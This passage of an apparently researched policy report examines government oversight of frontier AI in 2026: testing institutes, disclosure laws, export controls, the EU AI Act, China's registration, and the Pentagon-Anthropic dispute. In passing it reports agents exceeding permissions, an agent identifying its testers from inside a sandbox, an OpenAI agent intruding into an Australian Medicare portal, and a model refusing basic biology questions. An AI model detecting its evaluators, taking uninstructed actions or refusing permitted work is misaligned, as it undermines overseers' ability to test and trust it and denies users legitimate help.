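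The public learns much less. In the United States, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish test results or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing, and Altman called the process "productive". British ministers also disclose little. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests.

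### When the company can refuse

AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, needs companies' consent to test their models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Twenty-one months later, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

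In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced institute in the world, and that it continued to work closely with industry, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But funding and close work with industry don't help testers if a company decides to withhold a model.

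The American scheme is also voluntary, but the US government has more ways to pressure companies to take part. Mondaq's summary of the order suggests that participation may be close to compulsory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The order also lets agencies help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The US government may therefore get models that the UK government does not, but partly through pressure that no statute defines and that officials could use for other purposes.

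### Budgets, pay and turnover

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million for AISI. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

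Governments pay technical staff far less than the companies they test do. In 2025 the main US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 a year, and AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares.

A budget of $10 million doesn't pay for much testing. Suppose each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads. The budget would then pay for 40 people, with nothing left for compute. If a thorough test occupies eight people for a month, they could run five tests at once, or 60 a year. Five developers that each produced one new or updated model a month would use all of that capacity, leaving nobody free to investigate an incident. If each specialist cost $1 million a year, the budget would pay for only ten.

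The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make up for lower pay with unusual work and a looser organisation, which it describes as "like a startup in the government". Its staff can compare models from rival companies, which few people inside any one company can do, and their findings reach the Prime Minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

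Keeping staff is still hard. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director of AISI in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running AISI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by July, according to an opinion article in PoliticsHome.

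Leadership at the American centre has been even less stable. AP reported that a new director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has since been acting director. Such turnover particularly harms a body that depends on voluntary agreements, because companies lose the officials they had learned to trust, and those officials take their knowledge of each company's systems with them.

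A cheaper way to get expertise is secondment, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period. An engineer on secondment from a developer knows the newest systems, but later returns to that developer knowing how the government tests them. Secondments between government departments avoid this conflict, but they don't add to the specialists the state already has. The June order also widened cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists.

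People also move from government to industry. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information. A total ban on such moves would have a drawback, since AISI gets some of its expertise from people who have worked at the companies.

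Staff also need enough independence to report bad news. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AP reported in November that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while supporters think closer ties could bring the centre prominence and money.

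A tester who reports to the President's staff can, within hours, reach someone with the power to act. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so no outsider could tell if White House officials softened a finding. In August, members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

### What a test cannot show

Tests would miss some dangers even if every company cooperated and every post were filled. Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks and it never exceeds its permissions. If its failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. An agent that passed this test and carried out a million tasks a day could still exceed its permissions up to about 3,000 times a day.

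The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment for safe testing. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent can therefore find out who is testing it, although this does not show that it behaves better as a result. Testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue elsewhere.

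Tests can also miss serious mistakes that an agent makes on the way to a correct result. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. To catch these mistakes, testers have to examine all of the agent's steps, which takes more time and adds to the staffing problem.

Tests are better at finding weaknesses than at proving there are none. Testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They also found that some safeguards had improved. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. But the strength of safeguards varied between models, so a good result for one developer is little evidence that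 another developer's safeguards are strong.

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that developers' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement much closer (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published the letter the next day. The directors' main conclusion, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, was that AI may improve faster than people learn to supervise and restrain it if development continues as it is, though they "remain highly uncertain". They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,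 calls for global action* (2026).

Some of AISI's evidence for rapid progress comes from cyber tests. AISI had found that the length of task AI could complete without help was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the old rate and more than fivefold at the new one. This is strong evidence about speed in one field, but it does not measure how well AI can conduct AI research or how fast oversight is improving, so the directors had good reason to be uncertain.

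Burnham responded quickly to the letter, announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and saying he would seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. But the directors had also warned that signs of self-improvement might become available only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A government that examines finished models shortly before their release could miss the start of self-improvement, because it would happen inside a company.

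### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in Amodei's plan, could help with this problem because their access would be close to an employee's. They could watch a training run, read records of past incidents and see how staff use a model before its release. After Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

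Two months after the September promises, there were few visible results. In a November article on American oversight, AP reported that both chief executives were promoting independent evaluation firms, but that the companies could limit those firms' access and skip their evaluations. The article named no evaluator who had started work under the promises. The White House Accord's promise of outside auditors was in a similar position, because the administration had not explained how it would monitor what the companies did.

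Governments also do not automatically learn what evaluators find. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might discover that a model is evading its controls and have no right to tell an official. The contract therefore has to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can see models in internal use, whether they can go to a public body without the company's permission, and whether the company can dismiss them for doing so.

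AP reported that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies also hire their own evaluators. The two could do different work, since government testers can use classified knowledge and compare rival developers, while evaluators embedded in a company can watch it over months. A government could also place its own staff inside companies, but on the invented figures above, keeping four people at each of five developers would take half of the American centre's workforce.

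### What the law makes companies disclose

Disclosure laws apply whether or not a company wants to cooperate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, though the companies assess the risks themselves.

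Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

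SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer counts if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore argue that an agent's intrusion into a website is not reportable, even if it is the kind of early warning a regulator would want.

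Federal guidance uses a wider definition, but compliance is voluntary. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The agencies asked developers to share details of such incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The European Commission can demand information from developers under the EU's AI Act, a power best considered alongside the legal means of stopping a model.

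Legislators often start from what is already public. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Ogles (2026), who chairs a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman about it. Five weeks later Onwurah asked the British government what reporting requirements covered such cases and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In an AI-enabled attack, those reports would come from the victims, and only once they had noticed it.

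The intrusion into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, shows where delays occur. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal on 18 June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |
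| 6 October | A parliamentary hearing takes place | 110 |

More than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that delay, because it runs only from when a company discovers an incident. Better monitoring at OpenAI or the Australian agency, whose staff had apparently not noticed the intrusion either, could have. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to pass on what it knew. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of that wait. A 15-day rule might have changed nothing, because OpenAI would have met it if it discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August.

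Even then, the report would have gone to the wrong government, because California and New York require developers to inform state authorities, not the foreign country whose systems an agent has entered. The AI Security Institute says it had agreed in May with Australia's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings, but that agreement could not oblige OpenAI to tell either institute about the portal.

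## Legal power to stop or limit a model

A government that learns of a danger still needs legal authority to act on it. Stopping a training run, restricting a model inside the company, delaying a release and recalling a product are different acts, and a statute that permits one may not permit the others. Regulators have occasionally blocked an AI product in their own territory, as Italy's data protection authority did when it kept ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went much further, with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers worldwide.

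### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group could use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers worked with Anthropic to look for ways around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic says they spent thousands of hours on this in total.

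Researchers at Amazon then obtained information from Fable 5 about how to carry out a cyber attack, which led the government to act, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

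Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputed the government's reasons for the directive. The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other models on sale could produce the same results without users having to bypass any safeguard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

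CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no practical way to apply the order selectively, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. An internet connection shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Many requests also come from another company's software or an autonomous agent, with no identifiable person behind them.

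The penalties made a partial shutdown even riskier. A wilful violation of US export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. If Anthropic had checked 10 million users and wrongly admitted one in a thousand, it would have given access to 10,000 people whom the directive barred.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government let a small group use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the group as American cybersecurity firms, while DeepLearning.AI's article describes it as government organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

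In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The order lasted 18 days, but it left the company with open-ended obligations, some covering models it had not yet built.

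Anthropic also added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Within days, users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The company promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

### Export controls and deemed exports

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They mostly cover items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. US law also applies them to some transfers within the country. If an engineer in California shares controlled technology with a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". The ordinary rule exempts US permanent residents, but Anthropic's account of the directive mentions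 no such exemption.

The Commerce Department has not published the directive, so its legal basis must be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the 2018 export control statute as the most likely source. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. No previously known letter was as broad as this directive, which covers every foreign national and a product that had faced no export restrictions before.

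If that is the legal basis, a court might doubt that it applies. The reported concern was cyber attacks, which are not usually considered weapons of mass destruction. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting, because its customers received answers while the weights stayed on servers. The Commerce Department has long told cloud companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet does not in itself count as exporting the software. The government could reply that the statute also restricts the support Americans give to foreign weapons programmes, even if they send no product.

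Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to settle this. The 2018 statute exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Constitutional claims remain possible, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic had customers who could not use its best models.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, the President signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials no power to stop or limit a model. It only invites developers to submit their covered models for up to 30 days. Sobhan and Fenwick both place that period before the release to trusted partners, but Crowell & Moring reads the timing differently.

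Under the order alone, a developer could submit a model, learn that officials were worried and release it anyway. Export law gives officials more power, because they can impose a licence requirement on an individual company through an is-informed letter. The administration had promised not to create a licensing system for frontier AI, but within two weeks it had apparently used the existing export licensing system.

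The government's power to stop or limit a model can also affect a company that has received no directive, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners in late June and delayed the full launch until July. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote on 26 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", whereas Sobhan says the government requested it. No published document compelled OpenAI to agree, but it did so in the same month that its main rival lost two products in an afternoon.

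### Control and improvisation

The June directive is the strongest case so far of a state changing a frontier AI decision, judged by the tests of effect and enforcement. Anthropic wanted to keep selling the models and thought the government was wrong, but it complied within hours.

Officials appear to have improvised their use of this power. They had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch but did not act until three days after it. They left rival models on sale that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things, and they settled the conditions for lifting the order only after imposing it. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, which seems inconsistent with allowing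 one back on sale after 18 days with some extra filters.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. No test before release finds every weakness, so regulators need to be able to recall a model after release. Publishing the details of a flaw can help attackers, and regulators often close a case by negotiating. But without revealing the flaw, the Commerce Department could have stated what kind of threat justifies a recall, what a company must do to end one and whether the same rule applies to its competitors. Anthropic argued that its competitors could not meet the apparent standard either, because no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

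In its statement, Anthropic supported a government right to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

An export control may also be less effective next time. The worldwide shutdown happened because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider which of their users are foreign nationals and whether they can block them. A developer with a reliable check could obey a similar directive and keep serving Americans. That would suit a government worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence, but it wouldn't stop criminals in the United States or an agent that ignores its instructions regardless of who is using it.

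Abroad, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The EU has its own, slower means of removing a model from its market.

### The European Union's AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due well before training ends.

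The Commission would begin a case by demanding documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface and for source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

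The Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses, or that withholds information or access, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay up to €900 million.

These powers were four months old at the start of December 2026, and there was little public record to judge them by. Commission enforcement is usually slow. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law restraining large online platforms, began to bind Apple and Meta in March 2024, and the first fines came 13 months later. A developer will probably receive many questions before any penalty, and the questions may matter more. A company can decline to answer such questions under the voluntary American scheme.

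If the Commission had handled the Fable 5 case with its current powers, it would have had to gather information and probably evaluate the model before demanding that Anthropic reduce the risk. After an evaluation, it can make that demand only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Anthropic could have responded before any fine, and EU courts can cancel or reduce fines. This is much closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June, but a dangerous model could stay on sale for months while the process ran.

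The Act also has a gap before release, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research, even if that research produces its next commercial model.

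### China's registration before release

China makes companies seek approval before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots.

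The company first assesses its model or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which may test the service before passing the file to the national office. Under the technical standard published in 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and it must decline at least 95 per cent of them.

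The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", including anything that threatens state power or national unity. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unfair commercial practices. A test like this measures what a chatbot tells the public, but gives much less information about whether an agent can break into a computer network or stays within its permissions.

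China's regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so it has used this power far more often than Western governments have used theirs. It can also order a provider to correct or suspend a service, and it can have foreign services blocked. A company can ask for administrative review or go to court under general Chinese law, but it would be suing a regulator whose approval it will need for its next product.

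Registration has not obviously slowed Chinese developers down. They released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, according to a passage in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic from the conservative American site Hot Air. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover internal research. China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework warns that AI is showing a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, but the registration rules give the regulator no evident way to interrupt it.

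### The powers Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 is mainly about this period before release. He proposed a federal law that would require frontier companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for biological and cybersecurity dangers and for loss of control. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.

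Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and that a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless the model's safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. The law's strictness would depend on the thresholds, but he gave no values for them.

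Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models, probably with an exception for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait would cost a company less time than its length suggests, because research could continue with the previous model. Let w be the wait in days, and s the number of times faster that research goes with the new model than with the old one. During the wait the old model does work that the new one would have done in w/s days, so the delay is:

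w(1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays the successor by 20 days and a 90-day wait by 30. If it makes research three times as fast, the delays are 40 and 60 days. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, and more as AI takes over their work. The formula assumes that the successor would take at least w/s days to build with the new model. If models could build their successors faster than that, the old model might finish the successor during the wait, and the agency would need to use its power to extend the wait.

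*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. On the same figures, this would slow a successor by about five days, or nine if research goes three times as fast. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

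David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies making many small custom models cannot, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Amodei's exemption for smaller firms is meant to address this objection. However, Hot Air published a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a hundredth of what the leading models now use. If that is accurate, the draft would cover many more models than Amodei's essay suggests. Legislators could fix this with a higher threshold or, as in California, a revenue test.

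Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the assessments and tests would have "teeth". He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy. A company could do the same with federal risk assessments, formally complying without changing how it works.

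An American law would not bind China. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Hot Air. A single index is weak evidence about the overall gap, but if the gap is that small, even a 20-day delay could matter. Amodei would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

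### How the regimes compare

| Regime | When it applies | Evidence needed | How a company can contest it | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export directive, June 2026 | At any time; in practice, three days after release | None published | Negotiation; very limited court review | Foreign staff only |
| Executive Order 14409 | Before release, if the developer agrees | Classified cyber test decides which models count | Decline to take part | No power to restrict it |
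| EU AI Act | Some duties during training; restrictions once on the EU market | Documents, then usually an evaluation | Reply before a fine; EU courts | Largely exempt |
| China's Interim Measures | Before a public launch | Company's assessment, checked by the regulator | Administrative review or lawsuit | Exempt if there is no public service |
| Amodei's proposal | Before training, internal use or release | Risk assessments and tests; thresholds not yet set | An administrative process, not yet specified | Covered |

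None of the four existing regimes clearly lets a government restrict a model's internal use because the model is dangerous. The June directive came closest because it barred some Anthropic employees from the models, but it selected them by nationality, so a Canadian safety researcher would have lost access while an American colleague kept it. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack a month later was unreleased, so rules about public services or products on the market would probably not have applied to it.

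Officials can test a finished model, but before a training run they have only the developer's plans and forecasts, so they will sometimes block a run that would have produced a harmless model. A right of appeal is therefore most valuable under a law like Amodei's. But a company that can keep training during an appeal may finish the model before the court rules. A law could keep the block in place during the appeal and give the court a few weeks to rule. Amodei's outline leaves these details to a "defined administrative process", which Congress would have to specify.

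### What Congress has done

The closest existing bill is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei also wants the agency to be able to block a model that is too capable for its safeguards even when no disaster is imminent, because waiting until then may be too late.

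The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. This would be useful in an emergency, though someone would still have to decide when to do so.

Lawmakers also disagree about what role states should have in regulating AI. Amodei would have federal law set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. The June directive supports part of their case, since no state can control exports. But developers must now produce incident reports and publish safety frameworks because California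 acted while Congress did not.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Johnson said such legislation could not be rushed. Congress had still passed no AI safeguards when Amodei published his second essay, and any bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

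Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, which would require many Republican votes.

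## Government as customer: military contracts and terms of use

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without a new law. It can write them into the contract, require security checks before the product handles sensitive data, and buy from another supplier if the first refuses. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did all of this with Anthropic. Their 2026 dispute is the fullest test so far of what a government can get from a frontier developer by being its customer.

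Selling to the government had changed Anthropic's product well before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic then supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company also went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance.

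Buying also makes the government dependent on its supplier. Staff learn to work with one product, engineers connect it to databases and other software, and security officials approve it but not its rivals. An agency that switches has to do all of this again. Suppose an equally good rival charges $10 million a year, and switching to it would cost $15 million. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $5 million a year more than the rival before switching saved money. If switching cost $3 million, the supplier could charge only $1 million a year more. The supplier could also use this advantage to insist on terms the agency dislikes.

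Agencies can depend on a model they never bought, because contractors build it into their own products. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that removing Claude would require some of their members to re-engineer products they sell to the government.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

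Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, a model could combine scattered records, each lawful to hold, into a profile of every citizen.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov or enforce its usage policy by technical means. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said the company's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation is not fully in charge of it, so his account is the best evidence for the department's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto. Judge Lin found no evidence that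 the company had sought any other role in operations.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defence, which contradicts the claim that it was too dangerous to use.

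Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Talks still continued by email. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

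### What the designation does

The department used two procurement laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. Section 4713 of title 41, enacted in 2018, lets the department exclude a supplier from its own information systems and from the work contractors do for it.

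Neither law supports Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Both would still let an aircraft maker use Claude in its civilian business. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no basis in statute, but before a court blocked the ban, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

The wider ban also created most of the pressure on Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value. Anthropic would have lost far less if the government had simply not renewed the agreement, which may explain why Hegseth made a stronger threat.

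The threat still did not make Anthropic change its terms. On 20 November, the day after the company went public valued at almost $2 trillion, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic still barred the uses the military needed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". By the test of effect, the department changed its supplier but not what Anthropic was willing to sell. From late March, court orders blocked much of the pressure, so nobody knows whether the company could have withstood all of it.

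### OpenAI's agreement

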